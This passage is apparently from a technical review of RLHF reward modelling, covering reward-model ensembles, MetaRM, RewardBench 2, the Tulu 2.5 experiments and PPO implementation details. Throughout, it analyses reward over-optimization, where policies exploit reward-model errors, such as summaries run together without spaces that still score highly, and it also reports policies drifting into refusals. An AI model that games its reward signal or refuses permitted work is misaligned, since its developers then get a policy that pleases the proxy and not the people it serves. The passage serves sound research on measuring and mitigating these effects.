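The gold labels in those experiments contained no random errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained on human preferences.

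They trained five reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways:

- The mean of the five scores.
- The worst case, which is the lowest of the five.
- An uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

Suppose the five models score one answer 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0, and all of them score another answer 1.2. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2, because of a single high score. The second has the higher worst-case score, 1.2 to 0.9, and the higher uncertainty-weighted score with λ at 0.5, 1.2 to 1.08.

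The ensembles of small reward models, with 44 million parameters each, were tested using best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They improved the final gold score by about 30% on clean labels and up to about 75% on noisy ones, compared with the average single model. Taking the mean still led to over-optimization on the noisy labels, while the two cautious methods showed none.

In PPO, the cautious ensemble methods reduced over-optimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss in performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, stopping over-optimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it performed clearly worse. The ensembles also helped when Coste and colleagues used larger reward models or more data, so they weren't just compensating for small reward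 models.

This is good evidence that reward models were limiting these policies, because the better results came from the same labels and PPO algorithm. But an ensemble can only remove errors that differ between its members. Five models trained on the same pairs may all learn to score longer answers higher, and then even their lowest score for a long answer is too high.

### Contrastive training and MetaRM

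Another remedy is to keep collecting labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton extended their formula to k such rounds, assuming that a and b stay the same in each and that the distances add up:

R(d) = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Under these assumptions, the peak with k rounds is k times as high as with one, so three rounds would triple the possible improvement. The researchers expect the formula to fail when k is large. It also assumes fresh labels every round, which few open groups could afford.

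In the second half of the Fudan report, Wang and colleagues found that their reward model's internal representations of chosen and rejected answers were very similar. They added a contrastive loss, borrowed from earlier work on sentence representations. In its simplest version, the model processes the same text twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Training pulls these two representations together and pushes those of different texts apart, which should help the model distinguish between similar answers. With this loss, rewards rose more steadily during PPO, and the resulting policies were slightly better.

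Their other method, MetaRM, uses the policy's own answers. Wang and colleagues found that once PPO had changed the policy, the reward model gave its different answers to a prompt nearly the same score. MetaRM tries to restore the differences. For k answers to a prompt, it measures the spread of their scores as

J = (2/k²) · Σ sigmoid(|r_i − r_j|)

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. With four answers, J is 0.375 if all the scores are equal and approaches 0.75 as they move apart. Each training step then has four parts:

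1. Sample answers from the current policy and compute J.
2. Change the reward model's weights temporarily, in the direction that increases J.
3. Compute the ordinary loss on labelled preference pairs, using the temporary weights.
4. Work out the update that would reduce that loss, and apply it to the original weights.

The developer aims for a reward model that can both tell the new answers apart and rank the labelled pairs correctly. After each round of PPO, they repeat the process with the new policy's answers.

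Human judges compared the policy with the SFT model. The table gives the shares of comparisons that the policy won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Round | Harmlessness: won, lost | Helpfulness: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48%, 20% | 44%, 17% | 54%, 30% |
| 2 | 63%, 9% | 65%, 8% | 57%, 31% |
| 3 | 72%, 6% | 69%, 2% | 63%, 22% |
| 4 | 68%, 5% | 65%, 12% | 77%, 16% |
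| 5 | – | – | 69%, 19% |

Win rates rose for three rounds in dialogue and four in summarization, then fell. Each drop alone is small enough to be chance, but all three tasks showed one, and win rates judged by GPT-4 fell in the same rounds. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept growing while the perplexity of the answers rose and then dipped slightly. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that the reward was no longer fully reliable. The overall pattern looks like over-optimization delayed by a few rounds.

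One would expect this from the design. J grows when the scores of new answers move apart in either direction, so it grows just as much when the reward model spreads them out in the wrong order. Only the original pairs determine which answer should score higher, and they become less relevant as the policy changes. Part of the benefit may also be unrelated to accuracy, since Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model with widely spread scores trains a policy faster.

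MetaRM's best round also beat ordinary PPO, winning 67% of helpfulness comparisons and losing 5%. This overstates the advantage, because the researchers trained the MetaRM policy for three rounds and picked the best one. On new prompts from OpenAssistant and PKU-SafeRLHF, the MetaRM policies still beat both the SFT model and ordinary PPO, by a slightly smaller margin.

### Harder tests since 2024

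By late 2024, the best reward models scored above 90% on RewardBench, and researchers wanted tests that were more informative about the policies a reward model would train. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that combines a large set of crowdsourced human preferences with a set of questions whose answers can be checked. It applies 12 measures across 12 subject areas. To find out which measures matter, the Berkeley team ran complete RLHF training with different reward models and put the resulting chat models on a public platform, where people compared their answers.

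*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses sets of four answers instead of pairs. In most sections, only one of the four is right. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that hadn't appeared in earlier benchmarks, and the answers come from 20 models or from people. The sections cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

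A sixth section, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. If a reward model gives "red" 1.2, "green" 0.7 and the best wrong answer 0.5, it ranks both right answers above every wrong one. But a policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red (0.5) than by switching from the wrong answer to green (0.2). The section's score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

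Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to win three comparisons to pick the best of four answers. A reward model that is right on 92% of pairs would do this 78% of the time if its errors were independent, a drop of 14 points. The format's real effect is probably smaller, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer and errors therefore tend to occur together. Harder and less familiar questions would explain the rest.

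The highest average in the paper is 84.1%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general chat model used as a judge, got 79.5%. The Skywork model scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, two areas where UltraRM had done badly on the original benchmark. It scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, but no other leading model listed in the paper did better, and the lowest of them got 35.0%, ten points above chance.

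## What did the Tulu 2.5 experiments find to matter most?

A high benchmark score for a reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy. In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues tested whether it does, as part of a larger comparison. They started from one SFT model, varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts, and measured how much each change affected the final policy.

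The Tulu 2.5 experiments started from Tulu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Meta's Llama 2. They used DPO to train it on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately, and PPO to train it on five of those. Each policy was tested on 11 benchmarks in six categories, and its overall score is the average of the six category scores, so the benchmarks have unequal weight. TruthfulQA, the only test of truthfulness, makes up a sixth of the average. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, makes up a twelfth because it shares the reasoning category with another benchmark.

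Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. The table shows how each change affected the overall average, which was 56.8 for the SFT model.

| What changed | Overall average | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset, with DPO (14 datasets) | 51.5 to 61.0 | 9.5 |
| Preference dataset and its prompts, with PPO (5 datasets) | 55.9 to 62.2 | 6.3 |
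| DPO to PPO on the same pairs (5 datasets) | – | +0.1 to +1.2, mean +0.7 |
| Reward model, with PPO (4 reward models) | 61.6 to 62.8 | 1.2 |
| Extra maths and coding prompts, with PPO (4 reward models) | – | −0.3 to −0.7 |
| Prompts per PPO batch, from 64 to 512 | 61.7 to 61.1 | −0.6 |

*RLHF roundup*, an Interconnects newsletter post by Tulu 2.5 co-author Nathan Lambert, presents the results as a sequence. DPO on HH-RLHF added 1.3 points to the SFT model's average, switching to UltraFeedback added 2.9, and switching to PPO added 1.2. A larger reward model and extra reasoning prompts then brought no reliable improvement.

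The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. The paper reports two scores for the same setup, PPO on UltraFeedback: 62.2 in one comparison and 61.7 in another. In the conference version, Ivison and colleagues say the results come from single runs because of the computing required. If two runs of one setup typically differ by half a point, four such runs would span about 0.9 points on average by chance, compared with the 1.2 points spanned by the four reward models.

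### Which preference data worked best

The effect of the data is well above that noise, but its size depends on whether two outliers are included. The lowest DPO averages, 51.5 and 54.7, came from two sets of votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare answers from anonymous chat models. Training on them lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1 with one set and 67.3 with the other. Without these two sets, the DPO averages run from 56.2 to 61.0 and the PPO averages from 57.3 to 62.2. That PPO range of 4.9 points is still four times the range across reward models.

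Ivison and colleagues infer from the low safety scores that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. But volunteers who preferred an answer to a refusal could also have lowered the scores, because half of the safety score measures whether a policy refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones that resemble them.

More preference pairs helped only a little. Training on HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, gave an average score of 58.0, and training on HH-RLHF, with 17 times as many, gave 58.1. Cutting the StackExchange data from 500,000 pairs to 60,908 lowered the DPO average by 1.1 points, and cutting Nectar by two thirds lowered it by 0.8.

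The best data came from language models that had rated each answer separately on several qualities. UltraFeedback has both these aspect scores and an overall GPT-4 score for each answer. Choosing the better answer by the mean of the aspect scores gave an average of 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using the overall score. HelpSteer's strong result for its size also suggests that aspect ratings help, but the 0.7-point difference on UltraFeedback is only slightly larger than the gap between the two reports of one PPO setup.

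Ivison and colleagues also built three subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 10,000 prompts, using answers from strong, middling and weak models. The averages were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so answer quality made little difference. The researchers conclude that the choice of which answer to prefer matters more. But GPT-4 scored the answers in all three subsets, so the experiment doesn't directly test how much that choice matters.

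The variety of prompts also seems to matter. Ivison and colleagues split UltraFeedback by the six collections its prompts came from and trained on each part alone. Five of the six came first in at least one category, but none had an average above 58.9, compared with 61.0 for the full dataset. The full dataset is also much larger, so the difference can't be attributed to variety alone.

The Tulu 2.5 experiments used five of the preference datasets with both DPO and PPO. The two algorithms ranked the datasets in the same order, and the gap between the best and worst scores was 6.3 points with each. Since DPO has no separate reward model, this is evidence against the idea that preference data matter mainly because they determine a reward model's accuracy.

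UltraFeedback's lead also depends on what the benchmarks measure. Under PPO, it beat HH-RLHF by 4.3 points, and just over half of that came from TruthfulQA. Another 1.2 points came from instruction following, where GPT-4 scores two of the three benchmarks. Since GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, part of the gain may come from learning GPT-4's preferences.

The 6.3-point range in the PPO comparison combines the effects of the reward model's training pairs and the PPO prompts, because each dataset supplied both. Training a reward model on HH-RLHF and using it in PPO with UltraFeedback prompts would have helped to separate these effects, but the paper has no such run.

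### What PPO added to DPO

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in a paired test (p < 0.05). No gap was larger than 1.2 points, so the consistency across datasets is better evidence for PPO than any single gap.

On average, PPO scored higher than DPO by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The safety gain came entirely from the 2023 Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower on average. Most of the reasoning gain came from Nectar. Only the coding gain appeared on every dataset.

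The PPO policies were much more likely than the DPO policies to work through maths and reasoning problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. Ivison and colleagues suggest this as a reason for PPO's better reasoning scores. DPO may also explore less, because it learns only from the fixed answers in the dataset.

Training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took about three days with PPO, plus ten hours to train the reward model, compared with nine hours with DPO. Lambert had heard privately that PPO beat DPO by well over 5% in industry, far more than the improvement the team found.

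### Four reward models in the same PPO setup

To test the effect of the reward model separately, Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, they trained one on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mix of 259,851 pairs from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Nectar, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and PRM800K (a set of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems).

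All four PPO runs started from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model and used UltraFeedback prompts. The table also gives best-of-16 sampling results on eight of the benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 prefers the policy's answer to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K: best-of-16, PPO | AlpacaEval 2: best-of-16, PPO | PPO average |
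|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 60.5, 53.0 | 20.5, 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 60.5, 51.0 | 22.3, 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 67.0, 58.0 | 22.4, 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 67.5, 51.5 | 19.0, 31.6 | 61.8 |

The paper gives 60.6 as the best-of-16 average for the last model, but its scores on the individual benchmarks average 59.6.

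Training the smaller reward model on the mix raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the policy trained with it scored 0.6 points lower. The largest part of the rise came from the benchmark's safety section, where accuracy went from 52.2% to 85.9%. Judging refusals better was unlikely to improve the policy much, because the SFT model already scored 91.8 on safety and no policy with published category scores exceeded 93.4.

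The reward model also improved outside safety. Its accuracy on RewardBench's older preference test sets, whose labels are mostly human choices, rose from 67.9% to 73.7%. A gain of about six points would have counted as large in earlier comparisons of open reward models, but here it didn't produce a better policy.

The mixed data were less useful to the 70-billion-parameter model than to the smaller one. After training on the same mix, the larger model scored 65.9% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which is mostly code, while the smaller model scored 78.1%. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the larger model's greater capacity led it to fit the noisy labels in the StackExchange pairs.

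The larger UltraFeedback reward model did best overall. With best-of-16 sampling, it raised the SFT model's average by a reported 10.3 points, although the individual scores give about 10.0. It beat the smaller reward model by 4.2 points in that test but by only 0.6 points after PPO, about a seventh as much. The two averages are only roughly comparable, because the best-of-16 test left out factuality and truthfulness.

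Mathematics accounts for most of the 0.6-point gain in the overall average. The GSM8K score rose from 53 to 58, which adds about 0.4 points. The PPO score on BIG-Bench Hard, the other reasoning benchmark, fell from 51.0 to 49.8 with the larger reward model, as calculated from the category average. In best-of-16, the same change of reward model raised the BIG-Bench Hard score from 50.0 to 59.9.

Even the GSM8K gain is uncertain. Every GSM8K score in the paper's tables is a multiple of half a point, which would fit a test of 200 questions. If so, a five-point difference is ten questions, and each score has a margin of error of about seven points.

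### Why best-of-16 was better at maths

Best-of-16 scored between 7.5 and 16 points higher than PPO on GSM8K with all four reward models, but PPO always scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. Both gaps were largest for the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the mix. In best-of-16, it had the highest GSM8K score of the four, 67.5, and the lowest AlpacaEval 2 score. Its PPO policy scored 51.5 on GSM8K and had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score by almost five points.

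One likely reason is that the two methods apply the reward model to different prompts. Best-of-16 uses it to score answers to the benchmark's own questions, while PPO uses it to score answers to the training prompts, and the policy must then generalise to the benchmark. A reward model's ability to recognise correct solutions to school maths problems is of limited use if it rarely gets any to score during PPO.

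Ivison and colleagues tested this by running PPO on three sets of prompts:

- 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback
- maths prompts that they picked out of UltraFeedback and two large collections of real user conversations
- questions from the GSM8K training set

After PPO training on GSM8K questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best policy scored 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the SFT model. The training required only the questions, because the reward model scored the solutions. The result is below the 67% from best-of-16, but it suggests that a good reward model helps more when the training prompts resemble the test.

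The maths prompts helped less with the smaller reward models. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model, both kinds of maths prompt gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts, probably because the reward model was inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts. The smaller model trained on the mix and the larger UltraFeedback model also did poorly with the maths prompts from user conversations. The quality of the reward model seems to have limited PPO here, but only in one subject and on particular prompts.

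Adding maths and coding prompts didn't help a general chat model. Ivison and colleagues combined 20,000 of each with UltraFeedback's prompts, then sampled 60,908 to keep the total the same. The overall average fell slightly with all four reward models. They think UltraFeedback was already varied enough, and that the new prompts displaced some that were useful for other tasks.

### The same experiments on Llama 3

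The Tulu 2.5 researchers repeated part of the study with Llama 3 8B, a newer and stronger base model. All the reward models in this table were trained on UltraFeedback, and "mixed prompts" means the prompt set with extra maths and coding questions.

| Policy | Average | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Reasoning | Coding | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, SFT | 56.8 | 44.2 | 56.6 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 55.4 | 91.8 |
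| Llama 2 13B, DPO | 61.0 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 55.3 | 91.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, PPO, 13B reward model | 62.2 | 54.4 | 71.5 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | 55.8 | 72.3 | 53.9 | 47.3 | 55.4 | 91.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 62.4 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 48.4 | 55.3 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 61.3 | 42.6 | 59.2 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 58.0 | 92.8 |
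| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 64.1 | 50.4 | 71.4 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO, 8B reward model | 64.9 | 56.0 | 69.6 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO, 70B reward model | 65.8 | 55.8 | 72.8 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 58.9 | 53.0 | 62.4 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 | 91.0 |

The paper's text describes DPO as better than PPO on Llama 3, but PPO scored higher, 64.9 to 64.1. The larger reward model again brought a small gain, 0.9 points, mainly in reasoning and truthfulness. This second small gain makes it less likely that the first was pure chance.

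The last row looks more like a failed training run than a modest effect of the prompts. The reasoning score fell by 20 points, and the policy scored below the SFT model it started from. Ivison and colleagues note only that mixed prompts didn't improve performance. They had reused the settings from Llama 2, and Lambert reports that PPO hadn't worked as well on other base models. Ivison and colleagues rank prompts last in importance, but changing them produced the largest drop in any of the PPO experiments.

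The rankings also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained with PPO on private preference data, averaged 57.7, five points below the best Tulu policy. It scored 88.0 on truthfulness, far above any Tulu policy, but only 24.7 on reasoning, so a different weighting of the benchmarks could have put it ahead.

### The KL penalty and longer training

Ivison and colleagues also varied β, the weight of the KL penalty. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, the overall average dropped sharply when they lowered β from 0.05 towards 0.025. The average was less sensitive to β with the larger reward model, for which they used 0.0325 in the main runs. This fits earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to over-optimize, and it means a larger reward model may be worth using just because β needs less careful tuning.

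In the published plots, overall averages range from about 59 to 63, so the choice of β could matter more than the choice between the four reward models. GSM8K accuracy fell to roughly 40% at its lowest, below that of the SFT model. AlpacaEval 2 scores moved the other way and were highest at the lowest β. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4, which labelled the reward models' training data and also judges AlpacaEval 2. A policy that follows those reward models more closely therefore writes more of what GPT-4 prefers.

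Training for longer had similarly mixed effects. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with the larger UltraFeedback reward model for three passes through the prompts instead of one. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after about half a pass. The GSM8K score peaked at the end of the first pass. The AlpacaEval 2 score was still rising in the third, and the factuality score hardly changed.

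Over-optimization therefore began at different points in training for different skills. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training while maths and precise instruction following got worse. The PPO models that Lambert tried were long-winded and somewhat erratic despite high AlpacaEval scores, and he warns against trusting those scores blindly.

### Faults that destabilised PPO

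Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. To speed this up, Ivison and colleagues had the policy answer 512 prompts at once instead of 64, but still updated it on 64 answers at a time. By the time training reached the last 64 answers, the policy had been updated seven times since generating them.

At first, this made training severely unstable. The implementation, like most for PPO, calculated token probabilities and value estimates once for the whole batch, so later updates relied on outdated numbers. The value model's loss fell too slowly for the advantage estimates to be reliable. Recalculating the probabilities and values with the current models before each update solved the problem.

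After the fix, the larger batch cut training from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the overall average by 0.6 points. Generating four answers per prompt, with 256 prompts at a time, took 32 hours and lowered the average by half as much. None of these differences is much larger than the half-point discrepancy between the two reported scores for the standard setup.

Reusing each batch for several rounds of updates destabilised training, and continuing past one pass through the prompts sometimes made it collapse. The version that worked started the value model from the reward model's weights and gave a large negative score, such as −10, to any answer that hit the length limit.

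The implementation can matter more than the 0.6-point difference in the first table suggests, because that difference is between two working versions of PPO. A version with outdated value estimates may not produce a usable policy, however good the reward model is.

### Why better reward models helped so little

Ivison and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to turn a better reward model into a better policy, but they don't settle on an explanation. They note that earlier studies mostly reported only the reward model's own scores. They recommend a large reward model but add that a 13-billion-parameter one does almost as well. Ai2, which ran the study, still lists the policy trained with the larger UltraFeedback reward model as the best in the Tulu 2.5 release.

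RewardBench may have been the wrong test, because its prompts and answers differ from those the reward models scored during PPO. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, accuracy on the newer RewardBench 2 predicted a policy's improvement much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did, and it correlated negatively with improvement.

That could explain why the RewardBench score of the smaller reward model trained on the mix rose far more than its best-of-16 average. It explains less about the larger UltraFeedback model, which was accurate on the SFT model's own answers. For that model, the size of the gaps between scores may have mattered. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N, but not always for PPO, where too little spread in its scores slows training. So a larger reward model could pick better answers out of 16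 without giving PPO a much stronger training signal.

A study of much smaller models partly fits this explanation. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models with PPO to answer factual questions and got the best policies from moderately accurate reward models. On two of their three tasks, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one did. Nobody has published how much the Tulu reward models' scores varied during PPO, so whether this variation explains the Tulu results remains open.

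The benchmark average may also understate some of the improvement. Factuality and safety make up a third of the overall average. In the published category scores for Llama 2, factuality never rose more than 0.6 points above the SFT model, and safety never more than 1.6. An improvement in the other four categories would therefore shrink by about a third in the average.

Finally, the comparison between reward models may not have been fair. Ivison and colleagues didn't put the scores on a common scale before PPO. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, a β of 0.05 restrains its policy only as much as a β of 0.025 would with the other. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, a lower β clearly hurt the policy, so a wider spread of scores should have hurt it too, although they report that PPO worked well with different score ranges. They published the β comparison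 only for the two UltraFeedback reward models, and the two trained on the mix might have produced better policies with a different β.

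## Did PPO implementation choices matter less than the reward model?

Switching between working versions of PPO changed the Tulu 2.5 benchmark average by about half a point. Getting PPO to work at all was harder, and several groups studied that problem in 2024, with conflicting results. In one chat experiment, three refinements to PPO hardly mattered, but in another, replacing PPO with a simpler algorithm raised win rates by up to 32 points with the same reward model.

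### Twenty-five details behind a summarizer

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's TL;DR summarization work with Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers chose summarization because bad summaries are easy to recognise and short answers make training faster. They trained an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO policy at each of three model sizes, using four random seeds per size and the same learning rate for every run. GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

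| Model size | Accuracy on TL;DR | Accuracy on news articles | Agreement with GPT-3.5 | PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | 62.7% | about 40% | Two of four runs won under 20% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 72.6% | Better than OpenAI's 1.3B model |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 68.6% | 76.7% | Best run won nearly 80% |

Policies trained with more accurate reward models performed better, but both the policies and the reward models were also larger. The win rates therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the six extra points of reward model accuracy.

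Reward model accuracy varied widely between batches of labels, from 50.8% to 77.1% for the smallest model. It varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, yet two of the four smallest policies failed badly. Their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

In the two failed runs, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which at a β of 0.05 subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. Both runs still ended with a high total reward, so the reward model must have scored the run-together text highly enough to outweigh the penalty. PPO had maximised the reward it was given, and the fault lay in the reward model's scores. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this fault because it was nearly identical across seeds.

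Of the 25 details on the list, only six concern PPO itself. Ten concern the reward model, and the rest cover the data, the SFT model and the general setup. Several look minor but could ruin a run:

- Dropout has to be off. PPO compares a token's probability before and after an update, and with dropout the two numbers differ even if nothing has been updated. Clipping then reacts to noise, and the KL estimate becomes unreliable.
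- The end-of-text marker needs to be separate from the padding that fills short texts up to a common length. Training ignores padding, so a model that sees one marker used for both never learns to stop.
- The reward model's score is valid only at the end-of-text marker. In one example, a 1B reward model gave a summary 0.65 there but −1.83 two tokens earlier. PPO therefore gives any unfinished summary a fixed score of −1.

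Huang and colleagues mostly justify these details by explaining how the algorithm works, without measuring the effect of leaving them out. The only PPO detail they switched on and off was reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard spread. With whitening, the policies wrote shorter summaries and won less often. Among summaries of similar length, the policies did about equally well with and without whitening.

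Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same pairs in the same order. When answers were scored by how much training had raised their probability, the DPO models ranked held-out pairs less accurately than the separate reward models at all three sizes. This may give PPO an advantage over DPO that is unrelated to how well either is implemented.

### Three refinements, tested on chat and code

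Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from a basic version of PPO and added three refinements one after another:

- Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Updates then have a similar size whatever the scale of the rewards.
- Larger batches give each round of updates more answers to learn from. The basic version used 64 answers, and the default elsewhere in the study was 512.
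- A moving reference model replaces the fixed SFT model in the KL penalty. It is a running average of the policy's weights, so it slowly follows the policy. The penalty then mainly restrains how fast the policy changes.

For chat, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and scored its answers with an OpenAssistant reward model not used in training. For code, they trained Code Llama 34B on APPS and CodeContest, two sets of competitive programming problems. The table gives the share of problems solved within five attempts for APPS and within 1,000 for CodeContest.

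| Version | Chat score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On code, basic PPO made the model much worse, but PPO with the refinements clearly improved it. On chat, basic PPO alone achieved 94% of the total improvement. Each refinement was added on top of the previous ones, so its measured gain depends partly on the order.

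The code experiments can't show whether implementation matters more than the reward model, because they didn't use one. A program earned 10 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Batch size may have mattered so much because few programs passed. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no passing program 53% of the time, while a batch of 512 almost always contains at least one. A chat reward model gives every answer a graded score, so even a small batch provides a training signal.

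Xu and colleagues also changed the KL penalty and the preference data in the chat setup, so all three kinds of change can be compared on the same scale.

| Change | Chat score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Three refinements to basic PPO | 0.706 to 0.718 | +0.012 |
| β raised from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.718 to 0.629 | −0.089 |
| One helpfulness subset instead of all HH-RLHF | 0.718 to 0.602 | −0.116 |

Removing most of the data lowered the score by almost ten times as much as the three refinements raised it. But doubling β lowered it nearly as much as removing the data did, so a badly chosen setting can also do substantial harm. The measured effect of the data may be somewhat inflated. OpenAssistant's smaller reward model was trained partly on HH-RLHF, and if the one used here was too, its scores would favour a policy trained on the full dataset.

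A test on SafeRLHF, which labels each answer safe or unsafe, shows how the choice of pairs used to train the reward model can change a policy's behaviour. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs with two unsafe answers, the PPO policy's helpfulness score rose from 1.69 to 5.88, while its share of safe answers fell from 99.5% to 92.6%. When they also removed the pairs with two safe answers, helpfulness fell to −8.04 and the policy often refused to answer. Every remaining pair set a safe answer against an unsafe one, so the reward model learned only about safety. Because a refusal is always safe, a better PPO implementation would have trained the same refusals, perhaps faster.

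### Simpler algorithms with the same reward model

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) kept the reward model fixed and replaced PPO. They argue that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start from random weights, where a single bad update can do great damage. An SFT model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible next words, so its updates are less erratic.

Their simplest replacement was REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole answer as a single action and changes the answer's log probability in proportion to

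reward − baseline

REINFORCE needs no value model, which saves memory. Its reward includes the KL penalty, and its baseline is the average of all rewards so far.

A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The best answer has a baseline of 0.4, so its advantage is +0.8. The worst has a baseline of 0.8, so its advantage is −0.8.

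All the reinforcement learning methods used the same reward model for each combination of dataset and base model. GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers from the datasets. "Policy gradient" in the table is PPO without clipping, with the value model kept as a baseline.

| Algorithm | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, HH-RLHF, Pythia | Win rate, HH-RLHF, Llama | Tokens per answer, HH-RLHF, Llama |
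|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| Policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

RLOO with four answers beat PPO's win rate by 10 to 32 points, but this gap may overstate how much the choice of algorithm matters, because the PPO results look suspiciously weak. On HH-RLHF with Llama, the PPO policy's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, about one short sentence. In that setting, win rates rose with answer length across all methods except DPO, so a preference for longer answers could explain part of the gap.

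The ranking in *Back to Basics*, where PPO trailed DPO by 30 points, also contradicts the chat results of Xu and colleagues, who used the same dataset and a similar 7-billion-parameter model. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's answer 42% of the time and the DPO policy's 30% of the time. Human judges preferred PPO 45% of the time and DPO 29%, although they agreed with GPT-4 on only about 60% of individual comparisons.

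The base models and prompts differed, but the most likely explanation is that one group had a much better PPO implementation. If so, implementation matters a good deal, and outperforming PPO is little evidence that a new algorithm is better unless the researchers tuned PPO carefully.

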